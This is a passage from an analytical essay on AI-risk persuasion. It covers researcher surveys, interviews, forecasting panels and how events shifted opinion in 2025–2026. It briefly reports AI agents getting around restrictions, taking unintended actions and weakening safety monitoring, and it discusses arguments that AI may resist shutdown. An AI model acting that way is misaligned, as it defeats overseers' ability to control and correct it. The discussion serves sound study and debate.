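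Advocates can answer much of the objection by choosing their words. They can say "The company can't inspect this system and rule out dangerous behaviour", which makes clear who is responsible without claiming anything about a mind. This wording may be nearly as persuasive. Readers of the plain language-model packet were afterwards almost as willing to believe that humans could lose control as readers of the human-like one, and the small difference could be due to chance.

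## What AI researchers believe, and attempts to change their minds

AI researchers usually know the technology better than the advocates who try to persuade them. Researchers' opinions also matter more than most people's, because politicians and journalists ask them whether the risk is serious, and because they would do most of the technical work of making AI safer.

### What researchers said in 2025 and 2026

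More than half of the AI researchers who answered a recent survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). But a researcher could want this because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and still think extinction very unlikely.

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that once AI can do AI research, it may improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they don't ask for a slowdown itself. The letter doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree, and not everyone who works at an AI company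 is a researcher.

The best recent source of probabilities is a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026, it asked them for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

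| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who gives typical answers but isn't sure which scenario will happen should have an overall estimate for 2100 between 2% and 10%. Their estimate for extinction should be lower, since most catastrophes of this kind would leave survivors. The table also suggests that a researcher who comes to expect rapid progress may raise their estimate fivefold without hearing any new argument about why AI is dangerous.

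A different group of experts seems far more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, the 272 participants assessed 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if things carry on as they are. Even assuming practical precautions, they put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm.

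The two results are compatible because "catastrophic" means very different things in each. In the Delphi study, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. The other threshold, a tenth of the world's population, is about 800 million people, while a bad cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel also gave high estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35%. So a headline about experts expecting an AI catastrophe may not be about extinction.

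O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, suspected that a few powerful voices had pushed public debate towards extreme promises and threats. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked, among other things, "What worries you most about AI?" They read and sorted the replies by hand. In the Responsible AI UK article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team answers the title question, "Our survey suggests not."

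The question doesn't quite support that answer. Someone whose biggest worry is misinformation can also think there is a 5% chance of extinction, and would have no reason to mention it. An open question like this measures salience, which is still useful to know because a researcher who never thinks of extinction unprompted is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it.

The answers are also older than the paper. The researchers responded in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer (Tech Brew, 2025). Of those researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

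### Where the 5% comes from

In January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure comes from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, who emailed about 20,000 authors from five leading conferences and a journal. About 15% of them (2,778 people) took part. Kestin and Soares, who borrowed the wording of one of the survey's questions, report that the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

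The medians were also 5% or 10% in 2016 and 2022, depending on the question. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but had not yet published the results when it released a long defence of its methods the following year. The researchers' estimates are fairly low compared with those of other groups. An earlier American survey of the public found a median of about 15%. At a 2026 gathering of leading figures in AI safety, the 59 who shared their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment this century.

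Some researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, and not every researcher accepts that assumption. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

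Dietterich is right about some of the questions, but the question that produced the 5% figure doesn't contain that assumption. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and they could answer zero. The wording may still have suggested the idea to them, as YouGov's questions about extinction seem to have done with the public.

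AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of the other complaints. Because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, few people could have signed up because they were worried. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so hardly anyone left in disgust. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

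People like Dietterich, who refuse to take part because of their opinions, are a harder problem. AI Impacts later asked people who declined why. Only 12 replied, and 2 of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts infers from this that about 10% of refusals could be of this kind, though it doubts the figure is that high.

About 85 of every 100 researchers invited didn't answer, so 8 or 9 would have refused on principle. If those 8 or 9 had all said 0%, and everyone else had answered like the people who took part, the median for all 100 would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer is also 5%. So principled refusals alone probably didn't produce the 5% median, but nobody knows what the other 76 or so would have said. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation,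 suspects that senior people with full inboxes are the least likely to reply. That could raise the figure a little, because early-career researchers seemed more concerned in the 2022 data.

The median was also 5% among researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is AI Impacts' best evidence that researchers already worried about AI aren't responsible for the overall median.

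But if people who can't remember ever thinking about the question give the same number as everyone else, many of them may be using 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts replies that someone who thought the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. That's a good reason to think people who answer 5% don't consider the risk negligible, but it doesn't show that 5% is a careful estimate. AI Impacts itself says that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that respondents may have been imagining something other than literal extinction.

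Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives a more modest reason for running it. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and if that were true, the public could relax. The survey is strong evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence about how large the risk is.

### An hour's conversation with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about AI safety, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers they had submitted to two major machine-learning conferences, and the other five through informal recommendations. Most had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

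Gates asked AI researchers what they thought of two arguments that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous. The first was that such systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a system that is good at planning might resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death.

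The researchers were divided about both arguments. Some of those who rejected the first expected engineers to solve the problem in the ordinary course of building AI. Others thought tests would catch bad behaviour before release, or that a system could be useful and safe without perfectly matching its designers' intentions. Some said that humans also have alignment problems and that we cope with them.

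These objections dispute two premises that "nobody understands AI" leaves out: that tests won't reveal the problem, and that people won't be able to correct it afterwards. The comparison with humans is the easiest to answer. It is reassuring only if an AI is about as powerful as a person or an organisation, and the argument concerns much more capable systems. The objection about testing is harder to answer, because testing has worked well for most technology. An advocate has to explain why a system might behave well during tests and badly later, which takes longer than making the original argument.

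The most common objections to the argument about self-preservation were that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that led to it, and that people or other AI systems would be watching the system. The first objection assumes that the system's goal will be the objective its designers chose for training. A language model trained to predict the next word learns many things that nobody put in the objective, so its developers can't assume the two are the same. But a sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the model would learn a drive for self-preservation.

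About 22% of the researchers thought humanity would never build AI as generally capable as a person, usually because they couldn't see it happening from the progress at the time. This made the rest of the conversation difficult, since few people worry about a machine they think will never exist. But the belief wasn't always firm. Of the thirty people who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also gave a date. Gates checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation, so some may have changed their minds as they talked. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and AI progress looks very different now.

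Another 17 said they were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control, and 11 thought other large threats to humanity were worse. Many assumed that somebody else, perhaps the leading companies or the government, was dealing with the problem. This belief is one of the easier ones to change because it is about present facts. An advocate could have described in 2022 how few people worked on safety, and in 2026 could quote *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of the leading companies say that the world lacks the tools to slow down.

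### What they said five months later

Five or six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people) said it had led them to do something new at work.

This is an impressive result for one conversation, and ChatGPT can't explain it because it hadn't been released yet. But it doesn't mean that half of the researchers became worried. Gates asked a yes-or-no question about whether the conversation had affected their beliefs. Someone could honestly answer "yes" after learning that alignment research exists, or even after deciding that the arguments were worse than expected. Gates also both presented the arguments and asked about their effect, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had spent an hour discussing something else.

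The new actions are harder to explain as politeness, because people had to have done something, even if it was only reading a paper. Strangely, none of the people who reported a new action had told Gates during the interview that they might want to work on alignment. Researchers' stated intentions may be a poor guide to what they will do, although it's hard to be sure from about a dozen people.

Gates acknowledges another bias, which comes from not asking everyone the same questions. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates added the question partway through, and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If the other 39 people would all have said no, the true figure would be 25%. Similarly, 13 of the 55 people asked about alignment research were potentially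 interested in it, but Gates was less likely to ask those who had already rejected the arguments.

People who said in the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Gates takes this as a sign that asking people on the spot is informative. It might also mean that some people tend to say yes to a friendly interviewer and did so both times. Neither how soon a researcher expected human-level AI nor whether they accepted the two arguments predicted who would be affected, and almost nothing else did either.

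### What researchers like to read

Gates and Collin Burns also ran a small pilot study of written and recorded introductions to AI safety. They chose authors at random from three machine-learning conferences, and 28 of them rated several introductions on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them, and how informative they were.

The researchers most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which many people in the effective altruism movement admire, came last. In their comments, the researchers said they wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on fears or existential risk.

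Field recounts how Steinhardt describes the underlying difference. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. Philosophers start from very advanced systems and will use thought experiments that sound absurd when applied to today's systems. A researcher who has spent years learning to distrust claims without data will naturally prefer the engineers' approach.

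Several readers of the study pointed out that the winning pieces make more modest claims. Steinhardt's series discusses the danger from AI only in part of its last post, and its main point, that systems can change qualitatively as they grow, is much less controversial. One reader said researchers seemed to like safety arguments that left out the safety concerns. An article unrelated to AI risk could have won, much as AI Impacts' text about music nearly did.

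Gates and Burns didn't ask how much each piece changed readers' minds, so their study can't show which was most persuasive. One reader guessed that researchers who read Steinhardt would carry on with their careers unaffected, while those who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field with real arguments. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. The author's reputation may also matter. Another reader suggested swapping the names on the articles to test whether a piece seems "speculative" only when readers don't know the author.

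Readers of the study also argued about honesty. One thought uncontroversial articles might still be the better opening, because a researcher who starts thinking about the subject could become more receptive over the following months, or even work out the arguments independently. Another found this frightening, because if advocates choose arguments because they work rather than because they are true, the same technique could spread a false belief just as well.

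The first reader answered that the plan didn't involve saying anything untrue, and that sceptics were welcome to use the same approach. This is a reasonable defence of the order in which you present things, since a mathematics teacher also starts with what the class already accepts. The defence is weaker if the advocate never gets to the conclusion or hides that there is one, which is close to what Nate Soares criticises in people who talk to politicians about chatbots and bioweapons. The approach also has a practical problem, because advocates who keep testing articles and using whichever scores highest will drift towards articles that say less.

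### Four short readings

In Severin Field's 2025 survey, 111 experts rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned short passages, and rated the statements again. Field took the statements from objections raised in 42 of the Gates interviews, so the two studies address many of the same objections.

The first passage, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the worry about alignment. The second came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, describes a dramatic near future. The third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The fourth, a control, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI and didn't mention extinction.

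Afterwards, people were very slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small and uncertain to attribute to the readings. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, and some of their comments on the others were scathing. One person wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared extrapolating AI progress to believing that computer chips will keep shrinking for ever.

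Field suggests that experts have robust worldviews that are difficult to shift, which may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. After dropouts, only about 22 people remained for each passage. If individual changes in agreement had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference between two passages would be about half a point. Headlines about an AI catastrophe moved Hoes and Gilardi's readers by less than 0.3 points, and Field's study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

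The difference between this result and that of the Gates interviews is in the expected direction, because an interviewer can answer a particular researcher's objections, as the chatbot did with believers in conspiracy theories, while Russell had to guess what they would be. But the comparison isn't enough to conclude that an hour's conversation works and a five-minute text doesn't.

But the two studies measured different things. Gates asked people whether their beliefs had changed, while Field compared their answers. Someone who learns a new argument from Russell might well report a lasting effect months later, yet agree with all nine statements as much as before. Likewise, Gates's interviewees might have hardly moved on a five-point scale. To compare conversation with reading, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to one or the other and ask both groups the same questions, preferably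 months later and with someone other than the interviewer asking.

### Tools and agents

Although 77% of Field's experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said such risks were generally overstated. These views are consistent, since a risk can be real and still receive too much publicity. But because the two groups overlap, the 77% includes many people an advocate would call sceptics.

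Field found that people who think future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tend to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they want advanced AI sooner. Field calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool. People who hold the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, tend to expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, and they want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

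The distinction helps to explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. To someone who sees AI as a tool, "What if it doesn't want to be switched off?" is a confused question because tools don't want anything, while "We'll just switch it off" sounds naive to someone who sees AI as an agent. The forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing were divided in the same way, and the division resembles the split between design and emergence that Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests.

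Field probably makes the two camps sound too separate. The diagram of the clusters includes any pair of opinions with a correlation of at least 0.25, a level at which one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. On the statement that AIs will be tools without goals, the average answer was 3.06 out of 5, almost neutral, and 37% agreed. Many experts evidently have mixed views. The categories may also be getting out of date, now that companies sell systems they call agents. Some people can see these as tools that take many steps, and others as early evidence that AIs will be more than tools.

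### Whether unfamiliarity makes researchers sceptical

Many of the experts didn't know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard only the name. This is the idea behind Gates's second argument, that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. Those who knew the terms were more worried. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

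Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it. If so, these sceptics would be easier to persuade, because advocates would mainly need to explain the research to them rather than win an argument about it.

However, the pattern would look the same if concern came first. A researcher who finds the basic argument alarming will read more and soon come across these terms, while one who finds it silly won't. People who believe in astrology may also be more likely to know what a rising sign is, but that wouldn't show that astronomers are sceptical because they haven't read enough about astrology.

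The way Field recruited participants also strengthens the pattern. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field attended, and they were both very familiar with the terms and very worried. About 26 of the 111 experts knew scalable oversight well, and 4 of those 26 (15%) thought we could always turn AIs off. Around 10 of the 111 were safety researchers. If all 10 knew the term and none thought we could always turn AIs off, then excluding them would raise the figure to 4 out of 16, or 25%. That is still lower than 41%, but with only 16 people the gap could be due to chance.

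In any case, the link between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Other evidence is mixed on whether ignorance is the main cause of researchers' scepticism. In the Gates interviews, people who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. In the much larger 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't, and the median among those who had barely thought about it was the same 5%. If ignorance were the main cause, this last group should have given clearly lower estimates.

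The sceptical forecasters fit Field's explanation least well, since their estimates were roughly the same after weeks of study and debate. The self-described experts at Harvard didn't raise their estimates either.

So unfamiliarity probably explains some of the scepticism among researchers who have never encountered the arguments, but very little among those who have. A proper test would be to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and then ask the whole group about the risk some months later. Field's four readings were a very small version of this test and didn't show much.

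### Careers

There isn't much evidence that researchers dismiss the danger of AI because their salaries depend on it, as people who worry about AI sometimes suspect. If pay were the main influence, people in industry should be less worried than academics. Gates found no real difference between the two in how they received the arguments, and in AI Impacts' 2022 survey people in industry were more worried. Field's industry participants were a little more likely than the academics to call the risks overstated, but there were fewer than twenty of them. The 1,171 people who signed the July letter criticised a race that their own employers are in.

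This comparison can't rule out an incentive that both groups share. Academics also need grants and want to feel that their subject does good. Safety researchers have an interest in the opposite conclusion, since their field would shrink if everyone decided the problem was minor. In the Gates interviews, the researchers who accepted the arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities and to have more influential publications. Perhaps successful people risk less by holding an unusual opinion, or perhaps they had thought about the arguments more. Gates tested many correlations without correcting for the number, so this one may not replicate.

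Careers seem to affect what researchers do much more clearly than what they believe. Those who didn't want to work on alignment mostly said that they had other priorities, had the wrong skills, or weren't close enough to the leading systems. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first. Almost all of those who were potentially interested said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates concluded that an advocate should bring technical problems close to what the researcher already does, because someone who has just accepted that AI might be dangerous still needs something to work on.

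## Whether events change minds where arguments did not

Some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 wanted to see the problem in existing systems before they would work on it. The sceptical forecasters said much the same a year later. Since then, AI has improved faster than most people expected, and companies have disclosed a series of cases in which their AI agents misbehaved. If seeing what AI does persuades people more than reasoning about it, many people should have changed their minds by now.

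### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known people to change their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023.

Hinton told PBS that for about fifty years he had expected to make computers learn better by making them more like brains, and then suddenly realised that digital systems might already learn better than brains do. According to the New Statesman, he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. Brown reports some of his reasons for changing his mind in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. When one copy of a model learns something, all the other copies can have it at once, whereas a physicist needs years to pass on what she knows about quantum mechanics.

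Hinton "suddenly switched" his views, in the words Fortune (2023) quotes, on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He needed a further argument to get from there to an existential threat. Brown reports the argument that gaining control helps with almost any goal. Gates had put much the same argument to researchers a year earlier, and it was old even then. It is hard to know what Hinton used to think of it. A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes an earlier interview in which he largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios, but that is a second-hand summary.

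Bengio's account is more useful because he describes encountering the argument before the evidence. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he read an early copy of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument that a superhuman AI might pursue something its makers never intended, but he still believed AI research was on a good course, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

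When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then made progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks, and it probably did so without any new design principle. He shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

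So Russell's argument still mattered to Bengio, and ChatGPT removed his main reason for ignoring it, which was that the danger lay too far off. Someone who had never heard the argument could have been just as impressed by ChatGPT and simply looked forward to using it, as millions of people did.

These are also only two people's accounts, given after the fact. People tidy up their memories of why they changed their minds, and journalists tend not to interview the scientists who tried ChatGPT and carried on as before. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and wasn't alarmed.

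### Forecasts after ChatGPT

Surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 give a better idea of how typical the two men were, because ChatGPT came out between the surveys. In 2022, researchers as a group gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that date was 2047. This 13-year shift is large compared with the one-year shift between 2016 and 2022. The date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

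The median estimates of extinction risk did not change, staying at 5% or 10% depending on the question. On the question with the 5% median, the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, but only 149 people had answered it in 2022, so the margin of error on the change is about 4 points. On another question, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, the average chance respondents gave to an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, fell from 14% to 9%.

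The two surveys reached different people, and the second covered six conferences and journals instead of two, though Grace and her colleagues found no sign that this mattered much. A better explanation is that the main extinction question has no deadline. A researcher who believes advanced AI carries a 5% risk whenever it arrives has no reason to change that number when the expected arrival date moves from 2060 to 2047. The version of the question with a 100-year limit might have shown such a change, but the 2022 survey didn't include it.

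Bengio's case suggests that people can also take a risk more seriously because they expect it sooner, even if it is no larger. The surveys show little sign of this either. In 2023, 70% of researchers thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does, up only slightly from the year before.

### The demonstrations that sceptics asked for

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the questions that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

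Some events since then have come fairly close. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of their agents getting around restrictions or taking unintended actions on real websites, and OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help.

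None of this quite matches what the sceptics named in advance. Their examples included an AI interfering in an election by itself and a developer having to shut down a power-seeking system. The crux about AI models that copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation requires all three abilities outside the laboratory by the end of 2030. Breaking into a simulated network shows an ability such a system would need, and dodging a restriction shows behaviour it might display, but a sceptic could fairly say the question is still open.

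How far an incident should move someone depends on how surprising that incident would be if AI were safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and that agents are 95% likely to get round some restriction by 2026 if AI is heading for catastrophe. If she thinks this is only 10% likely when AI stays under control, the incident multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 9.5, and her estimate rises to about 0.9%. If she thinks all complicated software does strange things, and so puts the likelihood at 80% even when AI stays under control, the incident multiplies her odds by only 1.19, and her estimate rises to 0.12%.

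Both responses are consistent, and after an event people are tempted to claim they expected it all along. The 2023 study is valuable, even though nobody's views changed much during it, because the participants wrote down beforehand what would count as evidence. That will make it harder for either side to reinterpret the evidence in 2030.

An incident can also lower someone's estimate of the risk. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel on major risks from AI expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of the world's population. They might see a frightening but harmless failure as good news on balance.

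### Whether forecasters revised their estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about AI's importance in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The table shows the average level people expected AI to reach by 2040. The last column, from the second survey only, gives the share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

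| | 2025 | 2026 | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 42.0% |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them. In 2025, they most often chose the credit card level as the likeliest, and by 2026 they most often chose the electricity level. On one measure, they had come to expect faster progress than the experts did, predicting that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028 rather than 2030. Superforecasters have a reputation for not changing their minds, but they shifted noticeably in nine months of watching AI improve. Still, 74% of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

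But they were changing their minds about how much AI would matter. Superforecasters were also the most likely of the three groups to expect its effects to be good.

The evidence on danger is less complete. The median superforecaster in the May–June 2026 survey gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. That is higher than the experts' figure, so superforecasters aren't sceptical about AI doing serious harm. For catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, the institute's summary gives medians only for the experts. The superforecasters' 2022 figure for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, but these summaries include no matching figure for 2026 to show whether it has risen.

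There is an indirect reason to think it should have. According to the same summary, superforecasters in 2022 more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their median without that assumption was 0.38%, and four times that is about 1.5%. In 2026, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists and, if so, an even chance that this would happen by 2047. Together, these forecasts give about a 40% chance by 2047. If superforecasters still reasoned as they did in 2022, that chance alone would imply an extinction risk of at least 0.6% (0.4 × 1.5%). This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from different groups and the two surveys defined human-level AI differently. Even if it is right, the superforecasters' estimate would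 still be far below the experts' old median of 3%.

The panel also answered before the events of the autumn. Many of its members may have revised their estimates since June.

### Wrong about speed, or wrong about danger

Sceptics underestimated AI, but that may not mean they have lost the argument. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public made the least accurate ones. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

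Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Even Todd, who expected more progress than most of the institute's panel, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September.

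Todd chose which forecasts to score, and forecasters did better in other collections. In Epoch AI's comparison for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Most of the other medians were also fairly close, but the one for a hacking test was 20 points too low. These forecasts covered only 2025, though, and the big surprises came in 2026.

These forecasts were all about what AI would be able to do, how quickly companies would earn money from it, or how many people would use it, not whether it would escape human control. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about the people who predicted AI's abilities well. A forecast of 2026 that the writer Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021 got most of the technology right but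 most of the politics and culture wrong, and whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on politics and culture as well as technology.

The forecasters' overall records don't show whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, on AI and other subjects, whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups had done about equally well.

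Speed is still relevant to danger, however, since the median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. An expert with those views who thought only these two scenarios were possible, and gave the rapid one a 20% chance, would put the overall risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). If she raised the chance of rapid progress to 80% because of the past year's events, her estimate would more than double, to 8.4%.

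A sceptic who expected slow progress and relied on having plenty of time to fix problems should therefore be more worried now. A sceptic who thinks that even very capable AI will be easy to control was wrong about the speed of progress, but has no particular reason to change their mind about control.

### The warnings of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people who build AI began to sound more alarmed. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts. The main post had 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. Coxon's complaint, as Chivers summarises it in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), is that the industry is rushing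 towards superintelligence without having taken in what is at stake.

Others followed within days. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By mid-month, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

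Events may have changed some of these people's minds. They use the newest systems before anyone else does, and the July letter is about AI doing AI research, which they can watch happening at work. But Christiano had been writing about the dangers of AI for a decade, so what was new to him was that those dangers might come soon.

Coxon gives a reason to doubt that many of his colleagues had changed their minds. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press. If he is right, the change in September was partly in how much people were willing to say in public. That would fit Nate Soares's complaint about people who hide their fears.

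Researchers in general may have changed their minds about policy. In the 2023 survey, 35% thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced systems. The two surveys had different samples and wording, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it is towards more caution, whereas researchers' average estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome fell in 2023. The change came after both the incidents and the warnings, so the surveys can't show which of them mattered.

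### Why the order of events doesn't prove the cause

Several polls of the public followed the September warnings, and most Americans in them were worried.

| Date | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov asks how likely AI is to destroy humanity |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 13–15 September | *Politico*'s poll, as company heads call for a slowdown |
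| 18–21 September | *Economist*/YouGov poll |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac publishes its poll |
| 8 October | The Associated Press reports its poll |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose further incidents |

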